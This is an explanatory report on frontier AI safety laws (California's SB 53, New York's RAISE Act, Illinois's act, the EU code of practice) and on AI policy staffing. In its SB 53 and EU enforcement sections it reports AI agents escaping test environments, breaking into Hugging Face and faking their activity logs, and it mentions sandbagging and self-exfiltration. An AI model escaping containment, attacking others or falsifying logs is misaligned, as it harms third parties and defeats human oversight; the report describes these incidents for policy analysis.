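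Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, criticized the late amendments to SB 53 that narrowed who qualifies for whistleblower protection. California's general whistleblower statute still protects engineers who don't work on safety when they report violations of law. But SB 53 doesn't protect them if they report a danger when no law has been broken, a real loss compared with SB 1047.

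Only the attorney general can seek penalties, up to $1 million per violation. For a company just above the revenue threshold, that maximum is 0.2% of annual revenue. The penalties apply only to large frontier developers, so a start-up with little revenue that trained a very large model would have to report incidents but would face no fine under this law for not doing so.

SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. It overrides any rules on catastrophic risk that California's cities and counties adopted from 2025 onward.

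### How New York's bill came to resemble California's

New York's RAISE Act, sponsored by Assemblymember Alex Bores and State Senator Andrew Gounardes, both Democrats, kept more of SB 1047 than SB 53 did. The version that passed in June 2025, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), covered models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP at a computing cost above $100 million. It also covered smaller models distilled from a frontier model, meaning trained on its outputs, for more than $5 million.

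Under this version, a large developer had to put "appropriate safeguards" in place against an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and could not release a model that posed such a risk. It had to keep test records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests. The attorney general could see the developer's safety protocol with only the redactions that federal law required, and could ask a court for an injunction. Earlier drafts included outside audits and whistleblower protections, but legislators had removed both by June.

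Hochul did not act on the bill until December. MultiState (2025), a firm that tracks state legislation, wrote in October that it had earlier predicted Newsom's signature on SB 53 would give her political cover to sign RAISE. In New York, a governor can agree to sign a bill if legislators promise to amend it in the next session. According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, Hochul's alternatives during the negotiations were to substitute California's text or veto the bill. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes her signing memorandum, in which she complained that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity".

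Gounardes introduced the agreed amendments on 8 January 2026. The Assembly passed them on 11 March and Hochul signed them on 27 March, as BillSponsor's *New York Senate Bill 8828* records. The amended act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

The amended RAISE Act, published by the New York State Senate (2026), copies California's definitions and most of its duties almost word for word. Its opening findings also list wildfire forecasting among AI's benefits, as California's do. It no longer contains the release ban, the duty to implement safeguards, the rules on test records or the power to seek injunctions.

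New York added several provisions that California's law lacks. Developers must report incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. A new office in the Department of Financial Services, which regulates banks and insurers, will administer the law, and large developers will pay its costs. The office can write regulations and may consider additional reporting requirements. Large developers must file a disclosure statement every two years, and privately held ones must name everyone who owns at least 5% of the company.

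The table compares the main duties in SB 1047, SB 53 and the two versions of RAISE.

| | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | SB 53 (2025) | RAISE as passed, June 2025 | RAISE as amended, March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New models covered | Over 10^26 FLOP and over $100 million | Over 10^26 FLOP | Over 10^26 FLOP and over $100 million | Over 10^26 FLOP |
| Companies with the main duties | Any developer of a covered model | Over $500 million in annual revenue | Over $100 million in total spent training frontier models | Over $500 million in annual revenue |
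| Size of harm | Mass casualties or, for some harms, $500 million in damage | Over 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage | At least 100 people killed or seriously injured, or $1 billion in damage | Same as SB 53 |
| Published safety plan | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ban on releases that pose an unreasonable risk | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Ability to shut a model down | Required | Not required | Not required | Not required |
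| Outside audits | Every year from 2026 | None | None | None |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if life is in danger | 72 hours | 72 hours, or 24 hours if life is in danger |
| New whistleblower protection | Employees, contractors and some unpaid advisers | Employees who work on these risks | None | None |
| Largest penalties | 10% of the cost of training computation, then 30% | $1 million per violation | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
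| Start date | Never took effect | 1 January 2026 | 90 days after becoming law | 1 January 2027 |

SB 1047's largest penalties would have required actual harm or an imminent threat, whereas SB 53 and the RAISE Act let the state seek penalties for missing paperwork. But for a model that cost $1 billion in computation, SB 1047's penalty for a first violation could have reached $100 million.

### Who worked on the bills

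According to a California Legislature floor analysis, SB 53's sponsors were Economic Security California Action, Encode and the Secure AI Project, a nonprofit that works on AI safety legislation. The first two had also sponsored SB 1047, the same legislator's earlier attempt at an AI safety law. The Secure AI Project replaced the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which had sponsored SB 1047 with them.

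New York's records don't list outside organizations as sponsors in this way, so it is harder to tell what nonprofits contributed to RAISE, though Encode campaigned for it. Two of the 13 sponsors of RAISE's Senate version, George Borrello and Anthony Palumbo, were Republicans, while SB 53 had only Democratic sponsors.

Legislators and their aides played a large part in both campaigns. Wiener's office had to turn a report's principles into enforceable definitions within weeks, then negotiate changes until September. Bores and Gounardes had to get RAISE passed, negotiate with the governor's staff, and take a replacement bill through the legislature. This was governance work on AI safety, but a count of staff at AI safety organizations would not include it because legislative aides work for the state.

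AI companies were divided on SB 53. Anthropic endorsed it, saying it would prefer federal rules but AI was advancing too quickly to wait for them. OpenAI and Meta lobbied against it, according to Maginative's *Gov. Newsom Signs SB 53, Establishing AI Safety Reporting Requirements*. Both Anthropic and OpenAI expressed support for RAISE when Hochul signed it, after she had secured the changes. Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had funded a super PAC that opposed Bores's run for Congress.

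OpenAI's position on California legislation changed considerably within a year. In September 2026 it supported four of the state's AI bills, including one on independent safety assessments and one on standards for AI auditors, the Washington Examiner reported in *OpenAI backs slew of California AI bills while calling for national regulation*.

### SB 53's first year

Under SB 53, a company could face a penalty for breaking its own promises. The law changed companies' published frameworks less than one might expect, because the major developers already published them voluntarily. The first public allegation of a violation came in February 2026, when a watchdog group accused OpenAI of breaking its safety commitments by releasing the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI told Fortune (2026) that it was confident it had complied. As of early December 2026, California does not appear to have announced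 any penalty under SB 53.

Nobody outside the state government can tell how many incidents companies have reported. Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page links to a portal where developers and the public can file reports, but gives no totals. The reports are exempt from California's public records law, and the first annual summary is not due until 2027.

The law's most serious test came in July 2026, when OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped an isolated test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. At an Assembly hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow, a Cal OES deputy director, said the break-in "did not meet the threshold" for reporting under SB 53, according to Mission Local. The committee's chair, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with the law.

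Snow's conclusion is plausible but debatable. Nobody died or was injured, so only the provision on deceptive models could easily have applied. During a cybersecurity test, the agents faked parts of their activity logs, which could count as deceiving the developer. The law excludes only tests designed to elicit deception, and this one apparently wasn't. The state would still have had to find that the deception showed a materially increased risk of a catastrophe, which reasonable people could dispute.

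The definition of a safety incident in the June 2025 version of RAISE would have fit the break-in much better. It included the critical failure of technical controls and a model acting on its own without a user's request, if the event gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. The amended version uses California's narrower definition, although New York's new office may be able to require more reports.

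On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in, bringing claims under the state's unfair competition law and for public nuisance (Xinhua, *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures*, 2026). The state alleges that OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but disclosed only 27 publicly. OpenAI responded that the state was singling it out over a problem that every major lab has identified (Boone, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, 2026).

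The older laws gave Bonta more remedies than SB 53, which lets the attorney general sue a developer only for civil penalties. The unfair competition penalties are small, at $2,500 per violation for each defendant, but Bonta could also ask the court to order OpenAI to change its practices and surrender profits. So California's largest legal action against a frontier developer so far relies on laws that AI safety groups had no part in writing.

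### Illinois and California's next steps

Illinois became the third state with a law of this kind on 6 July 2026, when Governor JB Pritzker signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act. Legislators modeled it on the California and New York laws (Dougherty, 2026, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*). It goes further than either by requiring annual independent audits of developers' safety practices (Edinger, 2026, *Illinois’ Landmark AI Law Sets a New Standard for Oversight*). In October, AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compared the three states' laws.

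California has also begun to add to SB 53. In September 2026 Newsom ordered state agencies to develop new safety plans, reviving parts of the bill he had vetoed, according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). He had recently signed SB 813, which establishes a framework for independent organizations that assess AI systems, and AB 1405, which creates a state registry of AI auditors.

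The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) announced further recommendations on 18 November. Under these proposals, which are not yet law, the state would set its own baseline safety standards and require independent testing throughout a model's development. It could also order an emergency shutdown and limit the use of AI to design more powerful successors. Several of the proposals go beyond SB 1047, which did not give the state power to limit how companies use AI in their own research.

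### Better campaigning or smaller demands?

AI safety groups lost in 2024 and won in both states in 2025. They may have won because they had become better at legislative work or because the new bills required less.

The votes mostly support the second explanation. California's Senate gave SB 53 final approval by nearly the same margin as SB 1047, so the coalition could already win majorities in 2024. New York's legislature also passed a bill with a release ban and penalties of up to $30 million. The governor was the main obstacle in both states. Newsom vetoed SB 1047 and signed the weaker SB 53, while Hochul signed RAISE only after legislators agreed to amend it the following year to remove its most demanding provisions.

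Even so, choosing what to give up takes skill. Wiener based SB 53 on the advice of Newsom's own experts, which would have made another veto harder to justify. Anthropic's endorsement made it harder for opponents to argue that frontier developers could not operate under the rules. New York's amended act includes a regulator with its own funding and the power to write rules, which the stronger June version lacked.

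Whether the groups struck a good bargain depends partly on whether modest laws lead to stronger ones. Illinois is the best evidence that they can. Its legislature had passed the audit requirement by early June 2026, more than a month before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, so alarm over that incident can't explain the vote. Newsom's proposals are weaker evidence because he made them after the break-in, when he was under pressure to act.

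The compromise also had drawbacks. A former OpenAI employee told Mission Local that SB 1047 would have moved state AI policy forward by roughly two years, and Wiener believes it would have covered the break-in. Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel, said the state could have started setting up mandatory audits. Representatives Zoe Lofgren and Ro Khanna did not regret opposing SB 1047, and Khanna still preferred federal regulation.

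Some supporters of AI regulation worry that a modest state law could become the upper limit on regulation nationwide. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) argues that a federal law should require safeguards, prohibit releases that pose unreasonable catastrophic risks, and let agencies set standards. If Congress adopted SB 53's terms nationally and overrode stronger state laws, every state would be limited by the concessions made to win Newsom's signature.

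The two governors probably signed mainly because the demands were smaller. The groups' experience is more visible in how they kept their coalition together, won over a major developer and helped establish laws that other states could copy.

### The continuing work

Each large developer must review its safety framework every year, prepare a report for each new frontier model and send the state regular summaries of internal risks. It also needs people who can decide within 72 hours whether an incident is reportable in New York, and who can investigate complaints from employees. Much of this work requires both technical and legal knowledge.

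Both laws require state agency staff, but for different tasks. In California, Cal OES reviews incident reports, protects confidential summaries and must publish an annual overview from 2027. The Department of Technology must recommend updates to SB 53's definitions every year, and the attorney general must report on whistleblower complaints. An unpaid 14-member consortium will plan CalCompute if the Legislature funds it. New York's office will probably need a larger permanent staff because it must write rules, collect fees and keep a public list of developers, as well as review reports.

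Nonprofits have partly moved from passing laws to checking whether companies follow them. The February complaint against OpenAI depended on someone outside the company comparing its safety commitments with what it had done. Nonprofits also advise the agencies. *Trust but Verify* had 13 writers from organizations including the Carnegie Endowment, the research group GovAI and the AI evaluation nonprofit Transluce. It covers practical questions such as how detailed a framework should be and how Cal OES should sort incident reports.

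According to the report's contributor notes, Michael Chen later joined Cal OES, Stephen Clare and Alasdair Phillips-Robins joined Coefficient Giving, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar joined Anthropic, and Dean Ball, who had advised on the report, went to OpenAI. All five had already been working on AI policy, so their moves show demand for experienced governance staff but not a transfer of technical researchers into the field.

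## Who wrote the EU's code of practice, and what work did it create?

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is a voluntary document that sets out how developers of general-purpose models can comply with the AI Act. Thirteen independent experts, several of them AI safety researchers, led the drafting between September 2024 and July 2025. The code goes into much more detail than California and New York do about how a company should assess and limit the risks of its most advanced models. Those states let companies decide most of what their safety plans contain.

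### Why the AI Act needed a code

Most of the AI Act regulates AI by its use, for example in hiring or medical devices. Legislators added separate rules for general-purpose models during negotiations, and those rules began to apply on 2 August 2025. The rules cover "providers", companies that develop a model and put it on the EU market. Every provider must document its models, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the content used to train them (European Commission, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, 2026).

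Article 55 also requires providers of models with "systemic risk" to evaluate the models, assess and reduce their systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. The act doesn't specify which tests are good enough or how much risk is acceptable, so companies could not be sure they had complied, and regulators would have struggled to prove a violation.

The act left the details to codes of practice. Article 56 required these to be ready by 2 May 2025 and let the Commission write common rules itself if no adequate code existed by 2 August. Even companies that disliked the idea of a code therefore had a reason to help draft one.

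A model can be treated as posing systemic risk in two ways, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. First, its capabilities can match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The act presumes this if training used more than 10^25 FLOP, a tenth of the threshold in California and New York. PPC Land, a marketing news site, reported that the provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or expecting to reach it. The provider may argue that its model lacks such capabilities. Second, the Commission can designate a model below the threshold, using criteria such as its number of users. Revenue doesn't matter, so a start-up that trained a large enough model would have the same duties as Google.

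### What signing does for a company

A company that signs the code can show that it complies with the act by following the code. The European Commission promised signatories less paperwork and more legal certainty than other companies would get. Companies that don't sign have the same legal duties but must show compliance in another way, for example by explaining to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, why their own methods are adequate.

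The code's text, which the Future of Life Institute reproduces on its AI Act website, states that following the code is not conclusive evidence of compliance. The AI Office could in principle find that a signatory had followed every measure and still broken the law. That would be hard to justify in practice, because the Commission and the member states assessed the code as adequate in August 2025.

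### Nine months of drafting

The AI Office opened the process with an online meeting on 30 September 2024. *EU publishes General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Hill, 2025) reports that nearly 1,000 people and organizations eventually took part. They included AI companies, academics, nonprofits, rights holders and national officials. Participants joined four working groups and commented on each draft, but they didn't vote on the text. The chairs and vice-chairs, whom the Commission had appointed, decided what to change.

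One working group dealt with transparency and copyright. The other three wrote the Safety and Security chapter, and Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, list the nine people who led them:

- Matthias Samwald, an AI researcher in Vienna, chaired the group on assessing risks, with Marta Ziosi and Alexander Zacherl as vice-chairs.
- Yoshua Bengio chaired the group on technical safeguards, with Daniel Privitera and Nitarshan Rajkumar.
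- Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament, chaired the group on companies' internal governance, with Anka Reuel and Markus Anderljung.

Several of the nine already worked on the overlap between technical and governance research. Reuel had led the 2024 paper that set out the problems of "technical AI governance", Anderljung worked at GovAI, and Rajkumar had helped set up Britain's AI Safety Institute. The same small group of specialists was advising governments in both Europe and the United States. Rishi Bommasani, for example, was a vice-chair of the transparency and copyright group and also became a lead writer of California's report on frontier AI.

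The drafters published a first version in November 2024 and a second in December. The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) followed in March. It contained 2 commitments for all providers and 16 more for providers of models with systemic risk, and dropped the performance indicators that the second draft had attached to its measures. Participants had until 30 March to comment. The final code appeared on 10 July, ten weeks after the legal deadline and about three weeks before the rules began to apply. It had 12 commitments, 10 of them in the Safety and Security chapter. The drafters had merged some commitments, so the lower number does not by itself show that the code was weakened.

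Safety researchers probably had the most influence as chairs and vice-chairs, who controlled the wording. The influence of nonprofits is harder to trace. Groups such as SaferAI, a French AI risk management nonprofit, could comment on the drafts, but so could Google and Meta, and readers can rarely tell from the final text whose comment led to a given sentence.

### How technical ideas became obligations

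CSET, a think tank at Georgetown University, considered the Safety and Security chapter the clearest statement so far of how the EU expects frontier developers to test and secure their models. Many of the chapter's ideas came from AI safety research or from policies that a few companies had already adopted. One is to decide in advance which capabilities would make a model too dangerous to release without stronger safeguards. Anthropic and OpenAI published policies of this kind in 2023.

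A company that signs the chapter first writes a safety and security framework, which explains how it will manage systemic risk. For each model it must then identify the risks. Four are compulsory:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons;
- loss of human control over the model;
- large-scale cyberattacks;
- harmful manipulation of people.

The company must also look for other risks, including risks to fundamental rights, and analyze any that it finds to be systemic.

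Next, it evaluates the model. A careless test can make a model seem safer than it is, so evaluators must try hard to bring out its full abilities. The code also requires them to guard against sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance by the model, which is a research problem that nobody has fully solved.

The company compares the results with risk tiers it defined beforehand, usually in terms of what the model can do. It has to leave a safety margin, because tests are imperfect and models can improve after release. If the risk is unacceptable, the company must add safeguards or withhold the model. This requirement resembles the ban on unreasonably risky releases that legislators removed from New York's RAISE Act. However, the company sets its own tiers, so it could define acceptable risk generously, and the AI Office would then have to show that the definition was inadequate.

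Security measures must protect the model's weights from outside criminals, dishonest employees and any other attackers the company expects. The third draft had referred to a security level defined by the RAND Corporation, an American research organization. The final version instead describes the attackers, and the company sets a security goal to match.

Independent outside evaluators must also test the model, with two main exceptions. A company can skip this step if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough, or if the company has looked for qualified evaluators and found none. The second exception could matter a lot, because few organizations can test frontier models for biological or loss-of-control risks.

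Before release, the company sends the AI Office a report with its test results and its reasons for considering the risks acceptable. If something goes wrong later, the deadline for a first incident report depends on the harm:

| Type of serious incident | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the weights or a model copying itself out | 5 days |
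| A person's death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

The cybersecurity category doesn't require anyone to be hurt, so it would fit an incident like the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face better than California's definition did.

Some of the chapter concerns management. Commitment 8 requires companies to assign four kinds of responsibility for risk: oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. These terms were unclear enough that the European Commission published a report on them, *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026). The report applies standard methods of legal interpretation, compares the commitment with practice in other safety-critical industries, and ends with a checklist for companies.

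### Too strict or too weak?

Meta was the code's most prominent corporate critic. In July 2025 its global affairs chief, Joel Kaplan, said the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the scope of the AI Act. Google signed the code but complained that parts of it departed from EU copyright law, could slow approvals and might expose trade secrets.

The chairs answered, in a statement that the Future of Life Institute republished, that the code was a voluntary tool and their chapter was one way of complying with a subset of the act's obligations. This is a fair reply to the charge that they had invented new law, because a company that objects to a measure can propose another way to meet the same duty. The reply is less convincing in practice, because once most large competitors follow a code that the Commission has approved, a company that does less will have trouble persuading the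 AI Office that its approach is equally good.

Outside evaluation is an example of how hard it is to separate what the act requires from what the code adds. Article 55 requires providers to evaluate their models but doesn't require outsiders to do it. The act's preamble, however, mentions independent external testing "as appropriate". The code's drafters made outside testing the normal practice, with exceptions, which seems a reasonable reading of that phrase but not the only one.

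Civil society groups had the opposite complaint. Early drafts required every company to assess the risk of large-scale discrimination, but the third draft moved it to a list of risks that companies could choose to consider. Several members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the act protested that the drafters were narrowing a law that elected legislators had agreed on. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, two groups that monitor lobbying, argued in April 2025 that large AI companies had privileged access, including separate workshops with the chairs.

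The third draft replaced performance indicators with stronger reporting commitments. The final text also requires companies to consider fundamental rights when they look for further risks, though it doesn't put discrimination back on the compulsory list. There is a good legal argument for the narrower list, because the act defines systemic risks as those specific to the most capable models, and discrimination can come from quite simple software. The critics were still right that the code gave companies more discretion over harms to rights than over weapons or cyberattacks, which were the AI safety field's priorities.

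Providers' access to the drafting process is harder to judge. They had to explain what they could realistically do, and a code that no major developer signed would have achieved little. But the companies with the most to lose from a strict code could also afford to have several people comment on every draft, while a small nonprofit might have one.

### Who signed and who refused

*Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI signed the whole code. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, so it must show in another way that it meets the transparency and copyright rules. Meta still had not signed in July 2026. The first list of signatories, in August 2025, included no Chinese developers.

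The number of signatories is a poor measure of how many companies do the safety work. The European Commission's public list includes many small firms, most of which have no model with systemic risk. The Safety and Security chapter matters only to the few companies at the frontier.

### What the Digital Omnibus changed

In November 2025, while companies were starting to apply the code, the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments meant to simplify the AI Act. Parliament adopted it in June 2026 by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). The final regulation appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 24 July, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), and took effect three days later.

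The largest change was to delay the rules for stand-alone high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring, until 2 December 2027, and the rules for AI built into regulated products until 2 August 2028. The omnibus also banned systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of identifiable people without their consent.

Parliament's summary lists no change to the duties of general-purpose model providers, so the code kept its legal basis through a round of deregulation that postponed much of the rest of the act. The AI Office gained sole responsibility for AI systems built on a general-purpose model when the same company or corporate group develops both, although some sectors keep their own regulators. In this role, it can also carry out inspections remotely or on site. ChatGPT, for instance, runs on OpenAI's own models, so OpenAI will mostly deal with the AI Office instead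 of 27 national authorities.

### Enforcement since August 2026

Providers had duties for a year before the Commission could penalise them. On 2 August 2026 the Commission gained the power to demand documents, obtain access to models for evaluation, order corrective measures and impose fines, according to the law firm blog WSGR Data Advisor (2026). The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with €20 billion in turnover, the maximum is €600 million, far above SB 53's maximum for a single violation. Providers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

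The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers. Mätzler wrote that companies with systemic-risk models received additional questions about Article 55. The Spanish technology blog TIC's en la Web reported in *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026) that more than 30 providers got letters, but no official source seems to have published the list.

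By then AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic had broken out of test environments and attacked other organizations. 高 (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, reported that Brando Benifei, who had steered the AI Act through Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face break-in from a company blog post. On 11 September a Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said it was high time for providers to get their models under control. He added that in extreme cases the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall models, as Cornelißen (2026) reported in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*.

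The Commission moved more slowly than that warning suggested. In October it asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information about the incidents, according to dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026). In November it asked how many incidents had occurred, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessments and security, according to a Rapporteur article summarized in Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026). Citing a Bloomberg story, Stanciuc's *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (2026) reported that by 6 December the Commission was preparing formal investigations that could open that month or in January. The Commission confirmed only that it was assessing the replies. It does not appear to have fined any company under these rules.

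Both companies' agents escaped during tests, but the act generally exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, found that lawyers disagreed about whether the act applied. People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as failures of risk assessment. The Commission's case would be stronger for any model that was already on sale in the EU. If the Commission loses, the act will have a serious gap, because a model that can break into other companies' computers can do so before anyone sells it.

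Critics thought the Commission was too slow. Axel Voss, a German conservative in the European Parliament, said enforcement was not at the level he wanted, according to a POLITICO report summarized in Uuk (2026), *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*. Nonprofits that had commented on drafts of the code now campaigned for officials to use it. SaferAI helped organize a letter before August, and its policy lead, Chloé Touzet, told Soares that the first three to six months would probably set the tone for years. In November, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, three groups that work on AI policy or safety, urged EU leaders to build the capacity to verify companies' claims, because the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves.

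### The AI Office's staff and contractors

The Commission planned for more than 140 staff when it set out the AI Office's structure in May 2024. The office had about that many by July 2026, but most of them did not work on frontier risks. Published counts differ because they cover different groups. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) counted only the unit that evaluates models, while a Commission official gave Soares figures for the whole office and for two of its six teams.

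| Date in 2026 | Group counted | People | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 July | Model evaluation unit | 36 | Stan |
| 30 July | Whole AI Office | 145 | Soares |
| 30 July | AI safety team | 38 | Soares |
| 30 July | Regulation and compliance team | 34 | Soares |
| 27 September | AI safety unit | About 40 | New York Times, in Uuk |

McNeil (2026), in *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team*, reported that the office was expanding by 38 people who would begin monitoring AI companies. This widely read figure is probably misleading. According to Soares, the Commission had only proposed 38 extra posts, which depended on the EU's 2027 budget. The safety team also happened to have 38 members, so the two numbers are easy to confuse.

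The office also relies on outsiders, including its Lead Scientific Adviser, Alessandro Abate, a computer scientist at Oxford. A Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts advises both the office and national regulators. The panel's chair is Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher who has long worked on catastrophic risks from AI. Panel members keep their other jobs, so counting all 60 as full-time staff would greatly exaggerate the office's size.

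In 2025 the Commission also invited bids for about €9 million of technical assistance on AI safety. Five of the six contracts covered particular kinds of risk, including weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. The sixth was for software to run evaluations of AI agents. Contractors would model how harm could occur and build or run tests. This is technical safety research by most definitions, although a regulator is paying for it in order to enforce a law.

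### How much of the work is technical?

Writing the code was governance work, because the code was meant to turn a statute into usable rules. But the drafters needed to know what evaluators could measure and how models might deceive them, so some drafters were technical researchers. Most of the chairs kept their university or nonprofit jobs while they drafted, so, as in California, a count by employer would miss their contribution.

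Applying the code requires more technical work than writing it did. Of the ten safety commitments, those on analyzing risks, building safeguards and protecting weights mostly require engineers and researchers. Those on assigning responsibility and keeping records mostly require lawyers and managers, while setting risk tiers and reporting incidents requires both groups. Signatories don't publish how many people they assign to each task, so each group's share of working hours can't be calculated. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were already testing their models for dangerous capabilities before the code, so for them it probably mainly added documentation, outside evaluation and dealing with the AI Office.

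The two AI Office teams closest to the code are almost equal in size, with 38 people on the safety team and 34 on the compliance team. If the safety team counts as technical and the compliance team as governance, 53% of their combined staff are technical. That split is rough, since some people on the safety team negotiate with companies and some on the compliance team need to understand evaluations. Counting all 145 of the office's employees as governance staff would be a bigger mistake, because it would also add 73 people from four other teams, some of which promote the use of AI, to a count of AI safety staff.

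## Which policy organizations grew, and what do their staff do?

At least three AI policy organizations grew quickly after 2023: GovAI, a research institute in London; Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), which lobbies in Washington; and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the sponsors of SB 1047. The Center for AI Policy (CAIP) spent two years lobbying Congress for strict AI safety laws but ran out of money in 2025. Most people in US AI governance were still researchers that year. One count found about 3.6 for every advocate, though the ratio depends a lot on how one classifies policy analysts.

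### Staff and budgets, 2023 to 2026

Organizations report their size in different ways. GovAI's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) counts full-time staff, including visiting researchers. US nonprofits state in their tax filings how many people they employed at any time during the year. The 2024 figures for ARI and the Action Fund come from Siviq, a website that republishes these filings, and the Action Fund's 2023 figure comes from Cause IQ, a similar site. ARI's *Team* page is undated but was online in August 2026. The AI Policy Institute, a polling and research group, published its 2026 budget when it asked for donations.

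In the table, an empty cell means a missing figure, not zero.

| Organization | Main work | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GovAI | Policy research and training | | About 30 staff at year end; about $6 million spent | 40 staff at year end; $11.9 million spent | About 46 staff in January |
| Institute for AI Policy and Strategy | Policy research | | | | |
| RAND's AI work | Policy and technical research | | | | |
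| CSET | Policy research | | | | |
| ARI | Lobbying and policy research | $23,000 spent | 8 employees; $2.6 million spent | | 36 people on team page |
| Center for AI Safety Action Fund | Lobbying | 2 employees; $0.1 million spent | 4 employees; $2.4 million spent | | |
| CAIP | Lobbying | 4 volunteers in June | | 10 staff in January; closed in June | |
| AI Policy Institute | Polling and research | | | | $3.9 million budget |
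| Encode | Advocacy | | | | |
| Secure AI Project | State legislation | | | | |
| ControlAI | Advocacy | | | | |
| PauseAI | Protest and lobbying | | | | |
| Horizon | Placing fellows in government | | | | |

GovAI's spending almost doubled in 2025, but its full-time staff grew by only a third. Part of the extra money paid for a new London office and many more short-term fellows. 2025 was also GovAI's first full year as an independent organization, so its 2024 accounts may not be fully comparable. Its research team grew from 11 to 17 people, which is probably a better guide than spending to how much more research it can do.

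ARI and the Action Fund both started in 2023, so dollar amounts are more informative than their enormous 2024 growth rates. ARI raised $5.2 million in 2024, up from $0.5 million the year before, although donors had not yet paid $3.1 million they had promised. A sister organization with several of the same leaders had another $4.2 million in assets, according to its filing on Siviq. ARI's filing therefore covers only part of the operation, and some of the 36 people on the team page may work for the sister organization.

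Staff counts can be misleading because they can leave out contractors. The Action Fund had four employees in 2024 and spent $570,000 on them, but it spent about three times as much, $1.7 million, on outside lobbyists, lawyers and other contractors, according to Siviq.

The Action Fund spent $2.4 million in total in 2024, according to the same filing. Its spending on the SB 1047 campaign was probably well below that, because the fund also worked on federal policy.

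### What policy researchers do

GovAI's staff write papers for governments and AI companies and answer their questions directly. For example, Luca Righetti published a report in December 2025 on the risk that AI models could help someone make a biological weapon. AI companies test their models for this ability, but a government can't tell from a test score how much danger the public is in. Righetti used historical cases, expert estimates and forecasts to convert test scores into a measure of that danger.

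The report considers an AI system that raises by 10 percentage points the share of people with a science or engineering degree who can make a pathogen as complex as influenza, and that also helps them plan an attack. Righetti estimated that such a system might raise the annual probability of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker from 0.15% to 1%, which would mean about 12,000 additional expected deaths a year. Six subject experts and five experienced forecasters reviewed the work and reached similar middle estimates, but all were very uncertain.

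This is governance research by most definitions, since Righetti didn't build or test a model. But it only makes sense to someone who understands the technical tests, and companies could use it to decide when a model needs stronger safeguards. GovAI researchers also proposed a standard for how companies should report such tests and worked out how an outsider could check whether a company follows its own safety framework.

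The new laws are creating more of this work. In 2026 GovAI expected its risk management team to focus on how companies can comply with the rules in California, New York and the EU. It planned to expand its research team by 25% to 50% over the year, for a total of 21 to 26 people.

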